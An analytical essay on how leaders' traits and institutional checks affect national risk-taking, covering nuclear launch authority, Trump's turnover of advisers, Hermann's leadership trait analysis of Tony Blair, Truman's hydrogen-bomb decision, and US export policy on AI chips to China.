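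To order a launch, the president identifies himself to a military command centre with codes from a card he carries. Officers there verify the codes and send a short message to the missile, submarine or bomber crews, who check it against codes of their own. Land-based missiles require two separate launch "votes", according to the blog Restricted Data. These steps make it hard to impersonate the president but do not test his judgement.

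Experts disagree about whether the defence secretary has to transmit a president's order to launch nuclear weapons. In some official descriptions the order goes through him, but Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, told the historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes Restricted Data, that the secretary wasn't needed. Blair (2020) reports in *Loose Cannons* that most experts think nobody can veto a launch and that the president can order one without a declaration of war.

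The accepted ground for refusing an order is that it is clearly illegal. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, published an argument that a sudden attack on a country without congressional authority might meet this test. But presidents and Congress have never agreed on the extent of the president's war powers, and an officer would have to decide the question alone. Military lawyers also review the standard strike plans in advance, so the officer would probably have to argue that an otherwise lawful plan was unlawful in the circumstances.

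In 2017 Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces, told senators that he would have refused to proceed with an order he thought illegal. When they asked what would have happened next, he said he didn't know. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, pointed out at the same hearing that the president could replace a commander who resisted.

Officials' ability to restrain a president depends as much on time as on law. If sensors show missiles approaching, the president may have only minutes to decide, and any official who hesitates is in effect choosing not to respond. If the president orders an unprovoked strike, there is no such deadline, so officers could ask questions, call colleagues and wait. Launch crews have less opportunity to question an order because they see only a valid code. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could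 know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the air force discharged him.

Reformers want to let other officials veto a president's order to launch nuclear weapons. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law-journal article, argues that requiring consultation would not constrain a president enough, and proposes requiring the consent of both the vice-president and the defence secretary. Another proposal would require the attorney general to certify that the order was lawful. Congress has enacted neither proposal.

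### Loyalty and the change between Trump's two terms

Early in his first term Trump appointed several officials with reputations of their own, including the retired generals James Mattis and John Kelly. Mattis resigned as defence secretary in December 2018 after Trump ordered American troops out of Syria. Trump later agreed to leave several hundred there. Mark Esper, a later defence secretary, publicly opposed using active-duty soldiers against protesters in June 2020, and Trump fired him that November.

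Trump chose officials differently after he returned to office. Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in January 2025 on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote. In February Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, Milley's successor, and Hegseth replaced the services' top military lawyers, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. In May Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also became national security adviser, which left one fewer person who could disagree. In August Hegseth removed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, after the agency's early assessment cast doubt on Trump's claim to have destroyed Iran's nuclear programme.

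Officials still objected in 2026. Newspapers reported in February that General Dan Caine, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned of the risks of attacking Iran, although Trump denied that Caine opposed an attack. Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned in March in protest at the war, but the war continued. In April Hegseth forced out the army's chief of staff, Randy George.

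This kind of restraint can disappear quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each independent official has a 70 per cent chance of refusing a reckless order and each loyalist has a 20 per cent chance.

| Chance that officials block the order | Independent officials | Loyalists |
|---|---|---|
| One official must carry it out, and the leader cannot replace him | 70% | 20% |
| The leader can dismiss two officials who refuse and ask a third | 34% | 0.8% |
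| Two officials must both agree, and the leader cannot replace them | 91% | 36% |

If the leader can replace officials who refuse, all three must refuse in turn to stop him. The chance that they all do falls from 0.7³ (about 0.34) to 0.2³ (0.008) when he appoints loyalists. Requiring two people to agree helps even when both are loyal, but only if the leader can't dismiss them first. The example treats each decision as independent, but in practice one dismissal may frighten the next official into complying, or a public refusal may encourage that official to refuse too.

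The change of advisers may help explain why Trump took larger military risks in his second term, but Iran was also weaker than it had been in his first.

### Should unelected officials restrain an elected leader?

Those who defend internal restraint point out that officers swear loyalty to the constitution and must refuse unlawful orders. They add that elections cannot undo a nuclear war. Critics reply that voters chose the president, not his generals. The political scientist Peter Feaver argues that elected civilians have "a right to be wrong". According to Poole, Ford was troubled on constitutional grounds by the idea that commanders might join in any illegal action, and he considered the Schlesinger story a slur on the military's honour.

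Officials can also use the same methods to keep a war going. In November 2020 James Jeffrey, the departing American envoy for Syria, told the website Defense One that his team had routinely obscured how many troops remained there. Trump could not overrule the decision because he did not know about it, and voters could not judge him for it.

Open objection is easier to defend than concealment because a leader who receives a warning, a legal opinion or a resignation can still decide, and the public can later hold him responsible. Secret obstruction removes that responsibility and gives the next leader a good excuse to appoint loyalists. The hardest case is a launch order that is legal but insane, because an officer who objects openly may have time only to refuse.

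### What the indices miss and what research has found

If an adviser talks a leader out of a gamble, there may be no vote, ruling or public dispute to record. V-Dem's legislative and judicial indices do not measure a defence secretary's willingness to argue. V-Dem asks experts whether military appointments depend on merit or on personal and political connections, but those indices do not include the answers. Henisz's index does not change when a loyalist replaces the defence secretary, so a country could lose this restraint within a week while its scores stayed the same.

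Researchers have studied advisers' views more than their departures. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub analysed 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, after accounting for the president's own hawkishness. Because presidents choose their advisers and decide whom to invite, part of this relationship may reflect what the presidents already wanted.

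Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) compares how governments around the world organise security advice. He argues that the arrangements that give leaders the best information also give officials more power to punish them, so leaders who fear their officials accept worse advice and miscalculate more often. Experienced advisers also don't guarantee good planning. Elizabeth Saunders points out that Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and Paul Wolfowitz advised both George H. W. Bush in the 1991 Gulf War and his less experienced son in the 2003 Iraq War, which was planned much less well.

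There is little direct evidence on whether turnover among senior officials leads to greater risk-taking. Kathryn Dunn Tenpas of the Brookings Institution found that 92 per cent of the most senior posts in Trump's executive office changed hands during his first term, more than under any president since at least Ronald Reagan. But a turnover rate does not distinguish a reckless adviser's dismissal from a cautious adviser's resignation. To test the effect on risk-taking, researchers would need to know what the departing officials had opposed and whether their successors opposed it too.

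## Leaders who challenge constraints and leaders who respect them

Political psychologists call a leader who works within institutional limits a constraint respecter, and one who tries to overcome them a constraint challenger. David Cameron respected a constraint in 2013 when he accepted the House of Commons' refusal to support bombing Syria, although he could legally have gone ahead. Yoon Suk Yeol challenged one when he sent soldiers to stop a hostile National Assembly from voting. If leaders do differ in this way, the same legislature or general staff may restrain one leader but not the next.

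The political scientist Jonathan Keller explains why by distinguishing direct constraints from potential ones, according to Kaarbo's (2018) review of the field, *Personality and International Politics*. Direct constraints, such as shared power, stop any leader. Potential constraints, which Keller thinks are far more common, work only if the leader responds to them. A leader can usually override them at first, though the consequences may be severe later. Anthony Eden faced a direct constraint in 1956, when the United States refused to support a loan to Britain, whereas the vote Cameron lost was only a potential constraint.

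### Scoring personality from speech

Margaret Hermann, an American political scientist, developed leadership trait analysis to measure leaders whom no psychologist can examine. She assumes that the more often leaders use certain kinds of words, the more the ideas behind those words matter to them. The method has four steps:

1. Collect at least 5,000 words of fairly spontaneous speech, such as answers to journalists or legislators. Prepared speeches are less suitable because aides often write them.
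2. Run the text through software that contains a dictionary for each of seven traits and tags the words that indicate a high or low level.
3. Turn the counts into a score between 0 and 1. Someone who used 50 qualifying words such as "possibility" and 50 absolute ones such as "certainly" would score 0.50 for conceptual complexity.
4. Compare the score with those of a reference group. A leader is high or low on a trait if he is more than one standard deviation from the group's average.

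Dyson applied the method to Tony Blair in *Personality and Foreign Policy* (2006). He used every answer Blair gave to a foreign policy question in the Commons between May 1997 and the eve of the Iraq war in March 2003, more than 140,000 words in all. The table gives the average for each reference group, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Trait | What the software counts | Blair | 51 world leaders | 12 British prime ministers |
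|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in ability to control events | Verbs of action or planning by the leader or his group | 0.45 | 0.35 (0.04) | 0.33 (0.05) |
| Need for power | Verbs of attack, advice, influence or concern for reputation | 0.30 | 0.24 (0.03) | 0.22 (0.03) |
| Conceptual complexity | Qualifying words against absolute ones | 0.50 | 0.57 (0.04) | 0.55 (0.04) |
| Distrust of others | Nouns that suggest others intend harm | 0.10 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.08 (0.02) |
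| In-group bias | Favourable references to the leader's own group | 0.08 | 0.09 (0.02) | 0.07 (0.01) |
| Self-confidence | Words such as "I" and "my" that present the speaker as in charge | 0.39 | 0.41 (0.08) | 0.40 (0.05) |
| Task focus | Words about getting things done against words about others' feelings | 0.66 | 0.63 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.05) |

Blair's belief that he could control events was 2.5 standard deviations above the average for world leaders (he scored 0.45, against a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.04). His need for power was 2 standard deviations above the world average. About 30 of every 100 verbs he used expressed a concern with power, compared with 22 for the average British prime minister. His conceptual complexity was 1.75 standard deviations below the world average, and Dyson classified him as average on the other four traits.

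### From two traits to an orientation

Hermann uses belief in control and need for power to predict how a leader will treat constraints.

| | Low belief in control | High belief in control |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for power | Respects constraints; seeks compromise and consensus | Challenges them openly, but often fails because he is too direct |
| High need for power | Challenges them indirectly, from behind the scenes | Challenges them skilfully, both openly and indirectly |

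Blair belongs in the bottom right cell, but few leaders fit a single cell so clearly. If the two traits follow bell curves and are unrelated, only about 10 per cent of leaders will be clearly high or low on both, and nearly half will be average on both. Keller also calls the challenger and the respecter ideal types and places most leaders between them.

Leaders who challenge constraints can still be cautious about risk. *Who Leads Matters* (Hermann, Preston and colleagues, 2001) classifies both Fidel Castro and Hafiz al-Asad as challengers. Castro was closed to information that contradicted his views and spent decades trying to export revolution. Asad wanted to reach his goals at minimal risk, and found out how committed his opponents were before acting.

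Respecters may also take risks if the people around them want to. Eisaku Sato, Japan's prime minister during a long dispute with the United States over textiles, avoided committing himself until influential groups had reached a consensus. Hermann and colleagues expect leaders like him to avoid extreme policies, including bold peace initiatives, unless others push for them. A respecter surrounded by hawks could therefore go to war even if he did not want to.

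### Keller's study of crises

In *Leadership Style, Regime Type, and Foreign Policy Crisis Behavior*, Keller (2005) tested whether leaders' orientation to constraint changes what democracies do. He studied 39 leaders in 154 foreign policy crises and measured how central violence was to each state's response and how severe the violence became. To identify leaders who challenge constraints, he combined need for power with task focus, distrust and nationalism, rather than using Hermann's pair of traits.

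Democracies led by respecters were very peaceful, while democracies led by challengers and autocracies under either type of leader used more violence. This could explain the old puzzle of why democracies rarely fight one another but do not seem much more peaceful than other states towards the rest of the world. An average for all democracies would combine the peaceful respecter-led ones with the more violent challenger-led ones.

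Distrustful nationalists may, however, use force because they see foreigners as dangerous, whatever they think of their own parliament. If that fully explained their behaviour, challengers should differ from respecters as much in autocracies as in democracies. Keller's main contrast is instead between respecters in democracies and everyone else, which favours his account. But the 154 crises involve only 39 leaders, so they are not independent. If those leaders were spread evenly over the four combinations of regime and orientation, each group would contain about ten, and one or two belligerent leaders could change its result.

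In a second study, Keller traced how John F. Kennedy, whom he classed as a respecter of constraints, and Ronald Reagan, whom he classed as a challenger, made decisions in crises. Both governed under the same constitution, and Kaarbo reports that the comparison made Keller's hypotheses considerably more plausible. The labels fit less well for Kennedy's blockade of Cuba, which he decided on without Congress, and Reagan's withdrawal from Lebanon, where he gave way to his advisers. Such exceptions are consistent with an orientation that describes only a general tendency, but that kind of orientation is of limited use in predicting whether a leader will take a particular risk.

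Keller and Dennis Foster later studied the diversionary use of force, in which a leader attacks abroad to distract attention from trouble at home. They found that its use by American presidents from 1953 to 2000 was correlated with the presidents' distrust, conceptual complexity, self-confidence and belief that they could control events. Only nine presidents held office in those years, too few to separate the effects of four traits with much confidence. If the finding is right, an angry opposition may give some presidents a reason to use force, even if it restrains others.

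### Blair, Iraq and the House of Commons

A senior British minister said after the invasion of Iraq that Britain would not have fought alongside George W. Bush under any leader other than Tony Blair. Dyson largely agrees. American pressure is a poor explanation, because Bush offered Blair a way to stay out and the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that British troops were not essential. Blair did not get his view of Saddam Hussein from Bush either. In November 1997, before Bush was president, Blair privately told another party leader that Saddam was "very close to some appalling weapons".

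Dyson argues that Blair's unusually strong belief in his own control made him take the initiative, his unusually low complexity made him see the issue in black and white, and his unusually strong need for power led him to keep decisions within a small circle. In *The Blair identity* (2009), Dyson finds the same pattern in Blair's decisions on Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Afghanistan.

The Commons that Blair faced had the same formal powers as the one that stopped Cameron ten years later. Blair let it vote on 18 March 2003, when the troops were already in position and the invasion was two days away. Although 139 of his own MPs supported an amendment against the war, he won easily with Conservative votes. The minister's claim is too strong, because the Conservative leader, Iain Duncan Smith, also wanted to fight. It is more believable if limited to the other Labour politicians who might have been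 prime minister.

Dyson also compared Blair with Harold Wilson, who kept British troops out of Vietnam in the 1960s despite American requests. The two men's traits fit Hermann's theory, according to Kaarbo, but their parliamentary majorities differed. Wilson took office in 1964 with a majority of four, and Blair had a majority of more than 160 when he took Britain into Iraq.

A comparison of Turkey's choices in two wars against Iraq has a similar problem. In 1991 President Turgut Özal let American aircraft attack Iraq from Turkish bases, although his military chief of staff had resigned in December 1990. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament fell three votes short of letting American ground troops pass through the country. Kaarbo and three colleagues trace the difference to the decision-making styles of Özal and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. But the Americans asked for much more in 2003, and Erdoğan,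 who led the ruling party, did not become prime minister until two weeks after the vote.

### How far to trust the scores

Spontaneous answers reduce the influence of speechwriters but don't remove it, since a prime minister can guess what legislators will ask and prepare answers. He may also choose decisive words because voters like them. Blair's private remarks about Saddam matched his public ones, which is some evidence that he meant what he said in public. For leaders who rarely answer questions in public, researchers may have to rely on prepared text.

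Translation is another difficulty because the method counts particular words, and translators choose those words. Researchers have built dictionaries for several other languages, but a score from a Turkish dictionary cannot be compared directly with an average based on English. Each language therefore needs its own reference group.

A trait should also stay fairly stable when the subject changes. Dyson checked this by scoring only what Blair said about Iraq. Blair's belief in control stayed at 0.45 and his complexity at 0.50, but his need for power fell from 0.30 to 0.26, which Dyson attributes to the smaller sample of words. Dyson writes that the classification of the three key traits did not change. That is true if Blair is compared with British prime ministers, for whom the threshold for a high need for power is 0.25, but not if he is compared with world leaders, for whom it is 0.27. The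 fall also suggests that talk of war did not inflate the score, because Blair's answers on Iraq should then have scored higher than the rest.

Scores might also change with the office a leader holds. Esra Çuhadar, Kaarbo and two colleagues tested this in 2017 by scoring Turkish politicians who had held more than one post, such as prime minister and president. The traits were fairly stable, with task focus the most likely to change. This supports the method, although the evidence comes from only a handful of politicians in one country.

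The definition of a challenger is less settled than the scoring. Blair is an obvious challenger by Hermann's pair of traits. A simple average of the four traits Keller used, counting in-group bias as nationalism, puts him only 0.4 standard deviations above the average world leader, but 1.0 above when he is compared with other British prime ministers. Keller may have combined the traits differently. A researcher who can choose both the traits and the reference group has some freedom to make a leader fit the theory.

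Independent replication would limit that freedom, but much of the evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Keller wrote or co-wrote several of the later tests, including Keller, Yang and James (2022), in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*. Shannon and Keller (2007), in *Leadership Style and International Norm Violation*, compared Bush administration officials' traits with their positions on invading Iraq and singled out distrust as a predictor of support. They studied only six people, and in a sample that small, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow also found that distrustful leaders had more aggressive foreign policies, but their study covered only nine leaders.

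### A three-way interaction

The earlier equation for national risk, R, allowed constraint, C, to change the effect of a leader's trait, T. It assumed that a given level of constraint affects every leader equally. To drop that assumption, let O be 0 for a respecter and 1 for a challenger:

R = a + bT + cC + dTC + fO + gTO + hCO + jTCO + other influences

One extra unit of the trait still changes national risk by b + dC for a respecter, but by (b + g) + (d + j)C for a challenger. The three-way interaction coefficient, j, measures how much of constraint's moderating effect disappears when the leader is a challenger.

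In an invented example, C runs from 0 to 1, b = 0.8, d = −0.6, g = 0, j = 0.5, and everything else is zero. Without constraint, the pass-through is 0.8 for all leaders. Under full constraint, it falls to 0.2 for respecters but only to 0.7 for challengers. If one leader in ten is a challenger, the average pass-through under full constraint is 0.25.

A challenger would gamble (R above 1.6) if he or she were at least 2.3 standard deviations bolder than average, and about 1.1 per cent of challengers are. Since a tenth of leaders are challengers, about one leader in 900 would gamble, and almost all the danger would come from people who are both bold and unwilling to accept limits. A researcher who knew only the average pass-through of 0.25 would conclude that the country was safe, because at that pass-through a gamble requires a leader 6.4 standard deviations bolder than average, and fewer than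 one in ten billion is that bold.

Keller's study of crises supports part of this model, suggesting that h is positive, meaning that constraint reduces violence less when the leader is a challenger. It does not establish the size of j, which would require comparing bold and cautious leaders within each combination of regime and orientation. That comparison would divide his 39 leaders into eight groups of about five each.

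The groups would also be uneven. Hermann and colleagues report a correlation (gamma) of 0.56 between regime type and sensitivity to the political context among 110 heads of state who held office between 1959 and 1987. Among pairs of leaders who differed on both, the more sensitive one led the more democratic country about 78 per cent of the time. Part of the apparent effect of democratic institutions may therefore come from the respecters who tend to lead democracies. Respecters who rule autocracies and challengers who win office in democracies are scarce, but they are the most informative cases for separating the effect of institutions from that of leaders.

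## When heads of government decide a matter themselves

Even a leader who challenges every constraint leaves most decisions to other people, and his traits cannot directly affect decisions he takes no part in. For a given type of issue, the average effect of a trait on policy is roughly s × k, where s is the share of decisions the leader takes himself and k is the pass-through when he does. Suppose, hypothetically, that k is always 0.8. If a prime minister personally decides one tariff dispute in 50, the average effect on tariffs is 0.016. If he decides nine nuclear crises in ten, the average effect in those crises is 0.72. A study that pooled all his government's decisions would find that his traits had little effect, because most of those decisions would be about tariffs.

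### Leader, group or coalition

In *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How*, Hermann and Hermann (1989) define the "ultimate decision unit" as whoever can commit the state's resources on an issue without others in the government being able to reverse the decision easily. A predominant leader can do this alone, even if everyone else disagrees. A single group, such as a politburo or a cabinet, decides in face-to-face meetings. In a coalition, separate actors need one another's agreement and no common body has authority over them, as when an American president needs the Senate to approve a treaty.

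To identify the unit, a researcher first asks whether one person could commit resources on the issue despite opposition, and then whether that person uses this power. Francisco Franco left most of Spain's foreign policy to his ministers, but Hermann and colleagues report that he took charge when the agreements on American bases came up for renegotiation. If no such leader exists, or the leader gives others a veto, the researcher looks for a group that includes everyone whose support is essential. If there is no such group, the unit is a coalition.

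Hermann and Hermann asked one specialist on each of 25 countries to identify who could decide which issues between 1959 and 1968, and matched the answers to 5,185 foreign policy actions. They attributed 63 per cent of the actions to predominant leaders, 32 per cent to single groups and 5 per cent to coalitions, though they expected closer study to find fewer predominant leaders. On a scale from 1 (friendly) to 3 (hostile), actions by groups averaged 2.04, those by leaders 1.84 and those by coalitions 1.70, so groups were no more peaceful than individual leaders. Hermann and Hermann had predicted this from experiments in which discussion pushed people further in the direction most of them already favoured.

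They also compared predominant leaders who seemed closed to outside information, judging by their press interviews, with those who seemed open to it. The closed leaders made extreme commitments about 60 per cent of the time, and the open ones about 55 per cent. But "extreme" included doing almost nothing as well as committing resources irreversibly, so this is not evidence that closed leaders took more risks. The comparison also rests on only 22 leaders, and the significance tests treat each of their 3,256 actions as independent.

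Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues (2001) report in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking* that specialists and graduate students applied a later version of the framework to 65 cases in 31 countries. The outcome implied by the framework matched the actual outcome in 54 cases. However, the analysts already knew how each case had ended, and the cases were not a representative sample.

Researchers can also classify the same case differently. Hermann and colleagues cite Margaret Thatcher in the Falklands crisis as a prime minister who became a predominant leader, while Beasley and colleagues treat the crisis as a case where the cabinet agreed from the start. If Beasley and colleagues are right, Thatcher's boldness may have made less difference than it seemed.

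### What brings an issue to the leader

A leader has more reason to take over an issue when voters are watching, since they will blame him if it goes wrong. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little reason to master it and deferred to organised managers, who understood it and lobbied well. Culpepper found that the rules followed the managers' preferences. Managers could not rely on the same deference over executive pay, which angered voters.

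Culpepper wrote about the power of business, and his cases involve no military risk. Still, if politicians of all parties defer to the same specialists on an obscure technical issue, replacing the prime minister should change little. Public attention can increase a leader's influence, but it can also limit it by attracting opposition parties and journalists. A leader's traits probably matter most on issues that the leader cares about and few outsiders are following.

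Hermann and colleagues cite several studies in which authority contracted to the top of the government during international crises, even in democracies, and leaders escaped some of their usual restraints. But a leader with only hours to act may have to choose between plans that officers have already prepared. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had almost a week, which gave his advisers time to develop alternatives to an air strike. They were present for so much of the discussion that it is hard to say whether the decision was his or the group's. In *Resolve, Accept or Avoid*, Hermann, Stein and colleagues suggest that a decision may count as collective if a group takes part throughout a predominant leader's deliberations.

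Secrecy leaves fewer people able to object, but it can also keep information from the leader. Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb programme only after he became president in April 1945, although he had been vice-president for almost three months.

Leaders also differ in how much they want to decide themselves. In *The President and His Inner Circle* (2001), the political scientist Thomas Preston scored presidents' need for power and conceptual complexity from their answers to journalists, and rated their earlier experience of foreign policy. He then used archives and interviews with advisers to check whether the presidents behaved as these measures predicted. Those with a high need for power kept decisions within a small inner circle, while those with a low need delegated more. Experience affected how much they depended on their advisers' knowledge. Dwight Eisenhower, who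 had a lot of foreign policy experience, was closely involved in shaping policy. Truman had little and relied on advisers to prepare the options, but insisted on making the final choice himself.

Need for power can affect policy by raising both the share of decisions a leader takes personally and the influence of the leader's preferences on them. Researchers who study only decisions that leaders took themselves will therefore have too many leaders who like control in their sample.

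Terry Moe, another political scientist, gave personality a smaller role. He argued in 1985 that voters expect more of every modern president than the departments will deliver, so every president has a reason to move decisions into the White House. Andrew Rudalevige tested this in *Managing the President's Program* (2002) by tracing who drafted several hundred of the proposals that presidents sent to Congress between 1949 and 1996. He found that centralisation did not grow steadily. White House staff were more likely to take the lead when a proposal cut across several departments, and less likely when it was technically complex.

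Disputes between agencies reach the leader because nobody below him has authority over all the agencies involved. Officials who want to keep a matter away from him therefore have a reason to settle their differences first.

Complexity can weaken or strengthen the influence of a leader's trait, depending on whether specialists agree. If they agree, a leader who cannot follow their argument has little basis for overruling them and will usually leave the matter to them. If they disagree, somebody has to choose between them, and the leader can pick the advice that suits him and still cite distinguished experts in support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he decides 10 per cent of complex issues when experts agree, with a pass-through of 0.2, and 60 per cent when they disagree, with a pass-through of 0.8. Disagreement then makes his trait 24 times as influential, because s × k rises from 0.02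 to 0.48.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built American nuclear weapons. In a memorandum, he urged his colleagues to develop a much more powerful weapon, the "super" or hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion would ignite a form of hydrogen. Strauss (1949) wrote in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that he believed this memorandum had set off the government's review.

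The commission asked its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, for their opinion. On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort to build it. Six wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally, because it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The committee still recommended more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use.

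The commission normally decided on new types of weapon itself, after consulting the military. This time its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman a memorandum on behalf of the commissioners explaining why they could not (Lilienthal 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). They considered it their duty to ask him because the weapon was so destructive and the consequences of either decision so far-reaching. They also warned that the congressional committee on atomic energy was likely to act within weeks. Lilienthal and two colleagues opposed development. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to build the bomb if that failed or looked impractical.

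| Factor | Situation in the winter of 1949–50 | Effect on who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Public salience | A senator mentioned the bomb on television on 1 November | Made it hard for Truman to leave the matter to the commission |
| Crisis and time | Congress was pressing for action, but no attack was imminent | Gave Truman about three months |
| Secrecy | Few people saw the technical reports | Kept most of Congress and the public out |
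| Leader's interest | Truman had little technical knowledge but insisted on controlling nuclear weapons | Made him likely to take the final decision |
| Disagreement | The commission was split 3–2 and the military favoured development | Required someone above them to choose |
| Complexity | Nobody could prove that the bomb would work without building one | Gave scientists influence, then left Truman free to choose between them |

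According to *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Truman referred the question to a committee made up of Lilienthal, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson favoured the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's view was likely to prevail, and he came to support going ahead. Johnson also sent Truman a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff without first showing it to the other two. By 19 January Truman had told an aide that the paper made a lot of sense.

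The three men met Truman for about seven minutes on 31 January. Lilienthal had signed their joint recommendation, but when he began to explain his objections, Truman cut him short. According to Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who attended, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When the others said they could, he replied that the United States had no choice.

Truman's order was less cautious than it sounded. According to Nonproarchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he directed the commission to assess whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department. The General Advisory Committee had already explained that only building and testing the bomb could settle that question, so the order required the commission to try to build one.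 In the public statement quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Truman presented the decision as a continuation of existing work, telling the commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including this one.

### Choosing or only ratifying?

Truman may only have approved what the Pentagon, the State Department and Congress's atomic energy committee had already settled. Leaders often do this. Under Hermann and Hermann's own rule, the lower body made the decision if a superior approved its recommendation without thoroughly reviewing it or considering alternatives.

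General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, later described Truman's part in the bombing of Hiroshima as a decision not to interfere with existing plans. A second crew bombed Nagasaki under the same standing order as the first. Truman made a clearer choice on 10 August 1945, when he took control of any further use of the bomb. In ordinary government too, a president's signature is weak evidence that he made the decision himself. For *By Executive Order* (2021), Rudalevige traced the origins of hundreds of presidential orders in the archives and found that departments and agencies had helped to write most of them.

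Archives can help show whether a leader chose a policy or only ratified it. They can show whether the leader received a real alternative, and Truman did, since he had the commissioners' written arguments against the bomb from November. They can also show when the leader decided. Truman's remark of 19 January suggests that he had largely made up his mind before the committee reported, so the seven-minute meeting is poor evidence that he never considered the question. However, the Joint Chiefs had stated their position before he stated his, so he may still have been ratifying theirs.

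Historians can also compare drafts. Truman ordered a review of American strategy along with the bomb, and the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) quotes his directive in the same words that the committee of three had recommended. Truman may have simply ratified the committee's choice, but officials who know what a leader wants may also write it for him, so identical wording is better evidence of who drafted an order than of who made the decision.

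A leader's approval is more likely to have been a real choice if he had refused similar requests. In July 1948 Truman refused the military's request for custody of the atomic bombs. His approval on nuclear matters was therefore not automatic, and his decision on the hydrogen bomb was probably a real choice.

A leader can make a real choice that almost anyone else in office would also have made. Thomas Dewey, whom Truman had beaten in the 1948 election, would have faced the same Soviet test, Joint Chiefs and impatient senators, and he would probably have approved research on the hydrogen bomb too. Truman's own judgement may have had more effect on the order of events. Even the two commissioners most open to the bomb had initially recommended a secret approach to Moscow first, and he went ahead without one.

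## When a leader's psychology would decide national AI policy

The hydrogen bomb decision reached Truman because the government built nuclear weapons itself, and the agency in charge asked him to choose. Private companies build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), so many important choices about it never reach a head of government. A president can make other choices about AI without anyone's consent.

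None of the research on leaders' traits described so far covers AI policy, so applying it to AI is an inference. A direct test would have few cases to draw on, because governments have made most of their large AI decisions since 2022, under a handful of leaders. But the public record often shows who made a decision and who could have stopped it.

| Decision in the United States | Who takes it | Who could stop it |
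|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Commerce Department, under the president | Congress, by passing a law; the importing country |
| Military and classified use | Defense Department, under the president | Congress, through laws and money; a company that refuses to sell |
| Emergency order to a developer | Commerce Department, under the president | A court, usually after the order has taken effect |
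| Talks with a rival | The president | The rival; the Senate, if he wants a treaty |
| Licensing, liability and compulsory audits | Congress or a state legislature | Either chamber; the president or governor; the courts |
| Training and release of models | Companies | Boards and investors; the government in exceptional cases |

### Chips for China

American law lets the Commerce Department allow or block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The Trump administration used this power to change course repeatedly. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier limits. The administration reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher (2025) in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

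Late that year Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that he agreed after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that the government was to receive 25 per cent of the revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of the number the two firms had asked to sell.

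Trump set the direction, but officials decided how many chips each buyer could have. They approved all 150,000 that Tencent wanted but only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 that Alibaba wanted. Three unnamed people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Beijing could also block Chinese companies from buying the chips, and did so until around the middle of 2026.

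The reversals show that Trump had room to choose, but not that his attitude to risk determined the choice. He may have been bargaining over trade or simply found Huang persuasive. A comparison with Joe Biden helps a little, because the two presidents faced the same rival and chose differently. Biden's administration issued a rule in January 2025 limiting chip exports to much of the world, and Trump's announced in May that it would rescind the rule. But the governing party and the advisers had changed too.

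Congress may now reduce this freedom. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got legislators to drop a bill on chip exports from the annual defence act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that three tougher bills survived the same stage in December 2026. Support for them had grown after Huang briefly resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials are investigating for possibly diverting chips to China. One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. None had become law by early December.

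Trump could veto a separate bill on chips with little consequence, but vetoing the defence act would also hold up the legislation that governs the armed forces. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests he may have no choice but to bargain. He may not resist much anyway, since he has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

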